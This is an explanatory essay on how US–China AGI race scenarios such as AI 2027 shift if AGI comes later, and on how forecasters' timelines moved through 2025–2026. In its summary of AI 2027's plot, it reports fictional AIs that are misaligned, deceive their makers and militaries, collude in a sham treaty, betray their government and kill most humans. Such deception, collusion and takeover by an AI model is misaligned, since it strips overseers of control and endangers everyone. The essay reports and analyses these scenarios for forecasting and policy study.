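# How US–China AGI confrontation scenarios change if AGI arrives in the 2030s or later

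## The confrontation stories and why they are set in 2027 to 2029

A US–China AGI confrontation scenario is a forecast written as a story. The United States and China compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work about as well as humans do. One side pulls ahead, and the other has to choose between catching up, bargaining, sabotage and war. The best-known stories put the crisis between 2027 and 2029. Much of the plot depends on that date, so parts of it change if AGI comes in the 2030s or later. AGI could arrive later because the technology develops more slowly than these stories predict, or because governments agree to hold it back. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group behind the most famous story now wants such an agreement, a US–China deal that would spread the transition over perhaps a decade instead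 of a single year.

Superintelligence is the stage beyond AGI, when AI is much better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, treat AGI and superintelligence as points on one continuum of machine intelligence and study the transition between them. Forecasters use "takeoff" for the critical part of that transition, from AI that automates AI research to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts months and a slow one lasts years. A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive, usually given as a median year. Someone can have a late timeline and still expect a fast takeoff.

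The physical side of the contest is compute, the processing power available for training and running AI. It depends mainly on the number and quality of AI chips. American companies design the best chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of them. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted the sale to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. These rules and those of US allies are known as the export controls. They have been loosened as well as tightened. In December 2025 Burnham (2025), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, attacked a new deal that let Chinese firms buy better American chips immediately.

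*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article in the AI policy outlet Transformer, describes how three ideas spread together through US policy circles after the release of ChatGPT. The ideas were that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would hold a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose one's will on every rival.

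Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the most influential early version of the confrontation story in June 2024. In the book-length essay *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected automated researchers to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year. A later chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, bases its military argument on the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years helped the US-led coalition destroy Iraq's army in a 100-hour ground war. Aschenbrenner argued that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a rapid takeoff. He thought China could still compete by building power plants faster and stealing the algorithms. He considered a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break out of it too easily, and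 argued that the democracies would have room to slow down for safety only if they led by years. He also had a financial stake in the thesis through a hedge fund he launched soon afterwards, which Transformer reports manages over $1.5 billion.

### Why a scenario needs a date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents much the same material as Aschenbrenner's argument, but as a month-by-month narrative. Daniel Kokotajlo, like Aschenbrenner, is a former OpenAI researcher. Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text for general readers, and the other three authors came from forecasting and AI policy. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its readers number in the millions and include US Vice President Vance.

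AI 2027 gives dates for the events in its story because its writers found most claims about the future too vague to check. With dates, readers can judge years later who was right. The writers started from the present and worked forward a few months at a time, asking what would happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people.

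A scenario written this way needs a date, because the year determines how many chips each country owns, how good they are, which companies lead and who is US president. Up to the end of 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in compute, algorithms and test scores. After that it relies on guesses about how much AI will speed up its own development, and it states that its forecasts are less certain.

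The year in the title is easy to misread. When they published, 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, and their medians were later. Forecasts of this sort have a long tail: AGI can't arrive much sooner than now but could arrive decades on, so the likeliest year falls well before the point that splits the probability in half. Eli Lifland, one of the five, had a median of 2030 for the first big milestone in the story. (In July 2025 the authors moved their forecast's median for that milestone back by a year and a half, though they still called 2027 a serious possibility.)

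### The plot of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Until mid-2026, China's leader prefers factories to software and gives the country's AI companies little help. China holds about 12 percent of the world's AI compute, made up of smuggled chips, older chips and domestic chips about three years behind Taiwan's best. DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. Then hawks in the Communist Party persuade the leader to change course. The state pools the work of its AI companies in a collective under DeepCent and builds a Centralized Development Zone beside the Tianwan nuclear plant, which receives over 80 percent of China's new chips. Some party members already raise the idea of blockading or invading Taiwan.

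In reality, China's government has not clearly taken this step. In 2026, Transformer found no concerted government effort to centralize compute. It also found no mention of AGI or superintelligence in China's main AI blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, which is about spreading AI applications through the economy.

In the story, pooling the chips does not make up for weaker models, so Chinese intelligence prepares to steal a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the finished system. It expects to succeed perhaps once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The leadership must therefore choose between stealing the current model and waiting for a better one that it may not be able to steal. It waits, and in February 2027 China steals Agent-2, which triples the pace of OpenBrain's algorithmic research. OpenBrain detects the theft, and the President authorizes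 cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation. The attacks do little immediate damage because China has hardened the zone and cut it off from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan.

Takeoff begins the next month. The authors measured it with a multiplier, which is how many times as fast the company makes algorithmic progress as it would without AI help. For each step, they estimated how long humans alone would need, then shortened that time to account for the AIs' help.

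| Milestone | Meaning in *AI 2027* | Date in the race ending | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best human engineer's coding work, faster and cheaply enough to run many copies | March 2027 | 4 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the same for all cognitive work in AI research | August 2027 | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Vastly better than the best human at AI research | November 2027 | 250 |
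| Superintelligence | Much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 | 2,000 |

The authors thought it plausible that the year's progress would take up to five times as long, or a fifth of the time.

By August 2027 DeepCent is two months behind. With a multiplier of 25, two months equal about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress, and DeepCent's own multiplier is only 10, so the gap keeps widening. China now has 10 percent of the world's compute, while US companies together have 70 percent. Both governments start to consider force. Washington asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centers. In Beijing the doves suggest another theft and the hawks want action against Taiwan, where TSMC still makes over 80 percent of the AI chips America uses. China also approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but Washington would rather extend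 its lead.

In September, OpenBrain's safety staff find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is working against them and is misaligned, meaning it pursues goals its makers did not intend. They want to shelve it. The story splits at the decision, which a joint committee of executives and officials has to make knowing that DeepCent is two months behind.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. DeepCent slips to three months behind, and China's leader, afraid of both American power and misaligned AI, offers unprecedented concessions for a pause. The President agrees with OpenBrain's leaders that there is no reason to stop while they are winning. Through 2028, each country's AIs persuade its military that the other country is building terrible weapons. In 2029 the two countries sign a peace deal under which a jointly designed AI replaces both national systems. The deal is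 a sham that hides a bargain between the two misaligned systems, and in 2030 the new AI kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain loses its lead by retreating to a safer model. The President restores the lead by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to merge the rival American projects into OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of world compute from 20 to 50 percent. China fears that it will never close a five-to-one gap, so it wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't have one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint project and an international inspectorate without reaching agreement. By February 2028, American sabotage is slowing Chinese progress by 40 percent, and the President chooses a strategy labeled "We win, they lose" over a compromise.

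The AIs make a deal in July 2028. DeepCent's misaligned system secretly offers to betray its own government in return for a share of the resources in space. The public sees a peace treaty, which both countries enforce by replacing their chips with new ones that run only an AI that upholds the treaty. Around 2030, protests in China grow into a bloodless coup. Drones help the coup, the Communist Party's own AI sabotages the Party's response, and elections follow.

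Neither branch contains a US–China war, despite the planning for one. The AI Futures Project describes the trailing power's options as "war, a deal, or effective surrender", and in both branches the Chinese government makes a deal that turns out to be a surrender. The slowdown ending deserves less credence than the race ending. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of AI catastrophe, praised the scenario but argues in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the race ending is the only realistic path and that the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles". Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the slowdown ending second, to show how humans might stay in control, and concede that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

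### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, and its policy paper *2028*, released on May 14, 2026, sketches two scenarios for who will lead. In the first, Washington has tightened export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, with the lead still growing, so China gets the equivalent of a 2028 model only in 2029 or 2030. In the second, Washington has done too little or has relaxed the controls. Chinese models are a few months behind, and China makes up the difference by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces and by selling cheap systems abroad.

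Anthropic argues that a lead in chips should compound into a lead in models, because more chips let a company run more experiments, the experiments yield better algorithms, and AI systems increasingly do this research themselves. It says Chinese companies have stayed within several months of the frontier by smuggling American chips or renting them in foreign data centers, and by training their own models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The company argues that if both the chip access and the distillation are stopped, it "may be possible to lock in" the longer lead, but that the opportunity may not last long. The paper doesn't show how Anthropic arrived at 12 to 24 months, and Anthropic sells the models whose lead it wants the government to protect, so the figure is better read as a policy target than as a forecast.

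Much of *AI 2027* is missing here. Nobody bombs a data center or threatens Taiwan, and no AI turns on its makers. Anthropic objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The sharpest disagreement is over how an American lead affects diplomacy. Anthropic thinks talks with China on AI safety go best when America is far ahead, while the President in *AI 2027* gives America's lead as the reason for refusing to talk.

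### Five premises that depend on the date

Despite these differences, the stories depend on a few conditions specific to the late 2020s, each of which supports a particular plot development.

American control of the chip supply is the most obvious reason for these dates. It lets the President in the slowdown ending recover a lost lead by pooling data centers, and the lead that Anthropic says could be locked in would not exist without it. The evidence for this control in 2026 is strong. Feith (2026), testifying to the Senate Banking Committee in June, cited an estimate that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States that year. Aschenbrenner, unlike the other storytellers, thought China's existing chips were good enough. He expected electricity and construction to be the binding constraint, which gave China the better prospects.

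In these scenarios, China also has no time to build its own chip industry. In *AI 2027*, its leader commits to the AGI race in mid-2026, and superintelligence arrives about eighteen months later. In Anthropic's scenario, Chinese chipmakers are still years behind in 2028 and lack the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the most advanced circuits. China can therefore only steal models or threaten Taiwan, where America's chips come from. Both the theft and the Taiwan crisis depend on China not having time to develop its own chips.

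If takeoff lasts only months, a small lag becomes decisive. This is why OpenBrain refuses to pause, since a two-month pause would give up the lead, and why Beijing fears that waiting means surrender. That fear is the classic motive for preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later. Anthropic doesn't commit to a particular takeoff speed, but it expects AI to accelerate AI research.

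The stories also assume the governments that were in office when they were written. In Anthropic's good outcome, the Trump administration's export and adoption policies succeed in 2028. *AI 2027* leaves its leaders unnamed, but one President makes every American decision from the theft to the treaty, and one General Secretary responds. The American choice to press for victory depends on that President and his advisers. The election calendar also matters. The Vice President is trailing badly in March 2028, the treaty comes in July, and by September he is five points ahead.

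Finally, there is no time to negotiate. In *AI 2027*, China makes its first overtures in August 2027, four months before superintelligence. Engineers on both sides think they could verify a deal, for instance with tamper-resistant devices that report what each chip is doing, but neither government trusts the devices to stop the other from cheating, and neither wants to appear to give in. Human diplomacy therefore fails in both endings, and AIs draft the only agreements that are signed. Aschenbrenner, who also assumed a short timeline, saw no role for a treaty until one side had already won.

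## How the authors' dates moved later and then back

The *AI 2027* team moved its forecasts later during 2025 and earlier during 2026. By November 2026 it again expected AI to take over AI research in 2027. The sequence is easy to get wrong because the dates varied by team member and milestone, and journalists compared modes with medians.

The forecasts use four milestones. The first forecasts were for the superhuman coder, which the team later replaced with a slightly less demanding milestone, the Automated Coder (AC). This is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) matches or beats the best human experts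 at almost all cognitive work. The team defines AGI as TED-AI, a high bar that makes its AGI dates later than they would be under a looser definition.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the longest public records. All the dates below are medians except those in the last row.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
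| January 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | likely in 2027 | likely in 2027 |

### Later dates in 2025

Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was working on the scenario. They kept the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered that the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been "annoying". Alexander, whose own median was later, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than about four out of five possible futures.

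Before *AI 2027* was published, its authors' AGI forecasts had moved earlier by decades. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* shows Kokotajlo's median moving from roughly 2070 in 2018 to 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 at publication. Both forecasts then moved later, but by much less. Kokotajlo's moved to the end of 2029 in August 2025 and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's moved to 2033 in July 2025 and 2035 that November.

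Much of the shift to later dates came from a better model, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025. It starts from the coding time horizon measured by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of the coding tasks, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a set success rate, such as 80 percent. It had been growing exponentially, and the model extends the curve to the horizon that the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need.

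The model then adjusts the curve in three ways. Growth in compute and staff may slow as companies run into limits on chips, energy and money, which bends the curve down. AI that helps with AI research bends it up. Each doubling of the horizon may also be easier than the last, which would bend the curve up further, since an AI that outperforms humans on tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon. Once coding is fully automated, the model tracks research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The team based only some of the parameters on data and calls the others intuitive guesses.

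With Lifland's median parameters, the new model put the superhuman coder in December 2031. The old one had put it in January 2027. The team broke down the five-year difference:

- About two years came from a smaller speedup from AI before it fully automates coding. The old model had ignored the tendency of new ideas to become harder to find, and a bug had exaggerated the help that partly capable AI would give.
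- About one year came from slower projected growth in compute and staff.
- About one year came from counting the compute that experiments need, where the old model had counted only labor.
- About one year came from revised parameters, mostly for the time horizon.

The team said that these improvements to its modeling had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had. The longer timelines of late 2025 are therefore weak evidence that AI was falling short of expectations.

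Lifland moved the AC median from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and shortages of training data. His 80 percent range runs from mid-2027 to 2085. Kokotajlo mostly deferred to the model, though his intuition was that the events of *AI 2027* would happen in the same order and take a year or two longer.

In the model, late arrival tends to go with slow takeoff, partly because AI that gives little help before full automation also tends to give less help afterwards. Kokotajlo wasn't sure this was right, because if AGI takes longer, companies will have accumulated far more compute by the time it arrives, and takeoff could then be extremely fast.

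News coverage in January 2026 turned all this into a story about a delayed apocalypse. The Guardian, the Independent and others compared the old modal year with outputs of the new model, which exaggerated the change. They also implied that the outputs were Kokotajlo's view, when the model's website was showing results for Lifland's parameters by default. The "early 2030s" in these reports referred to automated coding and "2034" to superintelligence, both with Lifland's parameters. Kokotajlo's own medians were late 2029 for the Automated Coder and December 2030 for AGI. (Kokotajlo did mention a 2034 date for the Automated Coder, but only as the result if the time horizon grew at a plain exponential rate.)

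That conditional result shows how much depends on a single assumption. METR's research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a stronger example, in which the parameter that sets whether the time horizon grows faster than exponentially could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The note offers a model with 8 parameters in place of 33. It predicts near-complete automation of AI research in about 2032, which was later than Kokotajlo's prediction at the time.

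### Earlier dates in 2026

In February the team began checking its dated predictions against events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as in the scenario. At that rate, the takeoff that happens during 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in compute and staff, they moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July, more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75 percent.

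Individual results varied widely around the average. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the scenario predicted a score of 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best model scored 74.5. The worst result was for uplift, the team's newer name for the multiplier that drives the scenario's takeoff. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that uplift was only 17 percent of the predicted level, while benchmark scores and data center construction raised the average. Lifland and Kokotajlo attributed much of the shortfall to the scenario's starting value, which was too high because it predated their lower estimate of uplift in early 2025.

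The first large move back came in April, when *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median date for an Automated Coder forward from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its set of test tasks, and the new version showed faster growth in time horizons. METR's old estimate was a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, while *METR Time Horizons* now puts the rate at about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland chose 4.5. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

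In December, Kokotajlo expected the trend to slow, but it had not slowed by April. He reasoned that companies had been rapidly scaling up reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and couldn't keep up that pace once it took up most of their training compute. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also links the speedup to changes in how companies train and run models. On three of four measures, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models.

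In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) tried to depend less on time horizons, since nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon is enough. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI was making engineers twice as fast, that the extra speed (uplift minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of about 20. On these estimates, the extra speed has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, and gives May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because it includes AI speeding up its own development.

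The inputs are much less certain than the arithmetic. A METR study had measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's employees, surveyed in April, put their uplift at 4. Kokotajlo became more confident because extrapolations from time horizons, uplift and company revenue all led to similar dates. His AC median was now November 2027. Brendan Halstead, a colleague who joined the forecasting after *AI 2027*, chose January 2029, and Lifland chose January 2030.

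The team also raised its estimate of the overall pace to 70 to 90 percent of that in *AI 2027*. Political developments were further behind, since the team saw no sign of the Chinese centralization that the scenario puts in mid-2026. It still thought the scenario was about right in placing China six months behind, with 12 percent of world compute. So the technology could arrive nearly on schedule, before the Chinese government has entered the race that the scenario describes.

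### METR's estimate of the speedup at Anthropic

Three months later, a METR report changed the forecasts again. METR staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, ending in late October, doing the work of two to three full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

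METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. AP (2026) reported this more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR's main evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Including models from other developers lowered the figure to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities.

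METR also guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

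Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the report, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Capabilities depend on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times.

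Better algorithms require researchers' labor, L, and compute for experiments, C. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance, the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to L^½ × C^½. If C stays on its old trend, L has to rise by the square of the desired speedup, so progressing 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labor. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the labor required rises to perhaps 10 times. Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of about 12 times in informal polls. If the speedup leads to further speedups, Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

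The AI Futures Project published its revision, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), on November 10. Using METR's estimates, the team calculated that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, which corresponds to attributing about 80 percent of the extra speed to AI. By that measure, progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three, had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4 percent chance.

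All the forecasters now considered a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's previous median was the end of 2028. The forecasters gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. They also warned that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

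Several methods support the new date, but not equally well. Even if AI's research taste improves no faster than it has recently, extrapolating that trend gives a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027. Extrapolating the labor uplift that employees report gives mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, comes from keeping only the runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 estimate. That date is hard to trust because those runs are in the far tail of the model's predictions, and the team couldn't determine why the model had been wrong. The team published quickly because of the urgency, and thought any errors were very unlikely to overturn its main conclusions.

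### Who still expects a slower path

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer but questioned them within weeks. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that METR ruled out training compute as the cause of the acceleration but did not rule out experiment compute. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more chips for experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, running experiment compute at twice its trend level would by itself speed up overall progress by a factor of 1.24, leaving much less of the acceleration to attribute to AI.

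Tadepalli also doubts the uplift that Anthropic's staff report. He calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should rather lose 98 percent of its researchers than its frontier models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40 percent of headcount, or 30 percent of their team's compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3 and an overall speedup of only 1.10 to 1.12. The comparison probably understates AI's contribution, since GPT-5.2 was itself a useful research tool, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 is large enough that progress could be much slower.

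Tadepalli's other main objection is about what happens after AI automates AI research. People with long timelines often accept that this automation could come soon, but they doubt that it would quickly lead to AI that outperforms experts in every field, because that may require data from outside AI research that companies can collect only slowly. METR's report has no evidence on this second step. It makes 2027 more plausible for a Superhuman AI Researcher than for TED-AI, so people who already expected the second step to take many years have little reason to change their minds.

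In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how quickly AI has effects will depend on how quickly people and organizations change. They describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They take automated AI research seriously but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. On this view, the long timeline applies mainly to AI's economic and military consequences.

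The writer Zvi Mowshowitz's forecast is closer to the AI Futures Project's. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat less than 50 percent chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and would find it surprising but not shocking if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown. Small differences in how fast an exponential accelerates can produce large differences in dates, so Mowshowitz advises against any plan that works only if the crucial events happen in 2027.

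### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have erred in both directions over the past two years. In a survey of forecasts for 2025, respondents expected a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81 percent. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* concludes that forecasters as a group have little reason to change their views because they overestimated benchmark scores.

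In 2026, the forecasts that missed had mostly underestimated AI progress. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that models would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94 percent by September.

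Older forecasts also varied. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive by 2010, then in 1999 changed the date to 2040. Cotra's 2020 report estimated the compute needed for transformative AI by comparison with the human brain, and its median date was 2050. In a 2023 survey, AI academics gave a median of 2047 when asked about machines outperforming humans at every task, and 2116 when asked about automating every occupation. The AI Futures Project cites this survey as a reason not to rely on expert consensus.

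Recent forecasts have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it on the measures that matter most here, so this record gives no reason to treat a late date as the cautious default. But the *AI 2027* team has twice changed its main dates by years within a few months, and the latest change relies heavily on one report about one company, so the dates could change again.

### Three ways AGI could still come in the 2030s

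The simplest possibility is that the forecasters are wrong again. The speedup at Anthropic may turn out closer to 1.3 than 2, or employees may be badly overestimating how much AI helps them. In August, before the METR report, Halstead and Lifland, both on the team, each gave a 10 percent chance that even the Automated Coder would arrive very late, which meant after January 2050 for Halstead and after October 2070 for Lifland. Those probabilities are presumably lower now, but one quarter's evidence can't have reduced them to zero.

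Progress could also start fast and then slow down because of limits on experiment compute, chip production, money or data from outside AI research. AI might then automate most coding and much of AI research in the late 2020s but still take years to match experts in other fields. In that case, companies and armed forces in the US and China would already be using very capable AI by the 2030s, so the world just before AGI would look quite different from today's.

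Finally, governments could choose to delay AGI. From August onward, the team explicitly assumes in its forecasts that development goes as fast as technically feasible, so the forecasts don't estimate how likely a delay is. A median of 2027 on that assumption is compatible with AGI in the late 2030s if the United States and China agree to wait. In the November update, the team calls for an industry-wide pause and then an international agreement, the course it had set out in July in *AI 2040*. Such a delay would start when AI was already close to automating its own research, and it would last only as long as both governments kept to it.

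## A worked example: the 2032 scenario by an AI 2027 co-author

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, published in November 2025 by *AI 2027* co-author Romeo Dean, is the fullest version of the confrontation scenario with a later date. It came out when the *AI 2027* team's forecast dates were near their latest. In it, AI companies finish automating coding around the start of 2033, and then the plot splits into two branches. In the fast branch, an American company builds superintelligence within months and loses control of it. In the slow branch, China builds superintelligence first, in 2035, and keeps control of it.

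*AI 2027* leaves less than two years between China's commitment to the race and superintelligence. In Dean's scenario the gap is six to nine years, and most of the text describes what the two countries do in that time.

### China builds its own chips and robots

In Dean's scenario, China effectively bans American AI chips in 2025 so that its companies will use domestic ones. After a year of software bugs and inefficient hardware, the leadership understands how far behind the domestic chips are. So in late 2026 it raises subsidies for the chip supply chain from about $40 billion a year to $120 billion, or 3 percent of the national budget. Chinese companies use the money to hire engineers from Taiwan, Japan and South Korea. State hackers target ASML, the Dutch company that dominates lithography, the printing of circuits on silicon with light.

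Lithography is China's weakest point. The most advanced chips need EUV machines, while older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. Dean puts China 15 years behind ASML, because the Chinese toolmaker SMEE announced a DUV machine for 28-nanometer chips in 2023 and ASML had reached that stage in 2008. He assumes that China moves twice as fast as ASML did, because it can take apart ASML's machines, hire its former staff and follow a route already known to work. On that assumption, China would be mass-producing DUV machines good enough for 7-nanometer chips by the end of 2027 and making 5-nanometer chips with its own EUV machines by early 2031.

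Dean supports the doubled speed partly with spending figures, which are less convincing than they look. In the scenario, China's two lithography programs each spend over $10 billion a year. Together they would match ASML's research spending from 2000 to 2024, about $30 billion, in eighteen months. But with about 10,000 employees each, they would need fifteen years to match the 300,000 working years that ASML's effort took. If experience limits progress more than money does, China will not move this fast.

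By 2031, China makes more wafers of 7-nanometer or better chips than the West. Most of the West's wafers are more advanced, so once Dean adjusts for quality, China's output is only half the West's, up from a tenth in 2025.

Robots matter almost as much, because they help build and then run the chip factories. China had about 2 million industrial robots in 2024, at around $20,000 each. In the scenario, by 2032 it has 200 million, at $2,000 each, and its factories are making another 100 million a year. The United States has also spent $400 billion on robots, but at $10,000 each it has only 40 million. Dean based these numbers mostly on a guess that realistic video simulations would provide cheap training data for robots, but now thinks other sources of data are more likely.

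### The United States has the money but not the power plants

American companies spend 2026 to 2028 in what Dean calls a deployment race. They improve their products by training on user feedback, and a company with 100 times as many users can collect 100 times as much feedback, so the first to reach about 100 million users in a field becomes very hard to catch. By 2028 the top four AI companies have combined AI revenue of $1 trillion a year. By late 2031 four giants, which Dean guesses will be Alphabet, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI, are together worth over $60 trillion.

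Electricity supply grows much more slowly. American sites get few solar panels, and at inflated prices, because Washington restricted solar and wind power in 2025 and Chinese companies control steps in the solar supply chain. Makers of gas turbines plan two to three years ahead and keep underestimating demand. In 2028 American AI companies build more computing capacity abroad than at home, although capacity abroad is easier for Chinese spies to reach. Dean roughly estimates that around the end of the decade China is five times ahead in energy, talent and robots and five times behind in capital and compute.

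One reader doubted that energy would matter this much. They calculated that a chip that draws one kilowatt costs $20,000, while enough solar panels and batteries to run it almost around the clock in Texas cost about $4,100. Another reader agreed with the arithmetic but replied that the United States often stops people from building power plants where they are needed. The arithmetic also depends on the price of chips. In Dean's scenario, an American company in 2034 pays only $2,500 for computing power equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, so power would make up a larger share of the cost, even with more efficient chips.

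The scenario's account of American politics is less convincing. By late 2032, AI does about half the tasks that made up the 2024 economy, unemployment is 10 percent (7 to 8 percent in Dean's summary), and AI is the most important issue in the presidential election. J.D. Vance, who took office in 2029, wins reelection by making it harder to fire people and restricting some AI companions, and AI development continues at full speed. Dean says one of the questions that most need work is how likely unemployment is to lead to a slowdown, and perhaps to coordination with China.

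### The fast branch: an American lead and a lost planet

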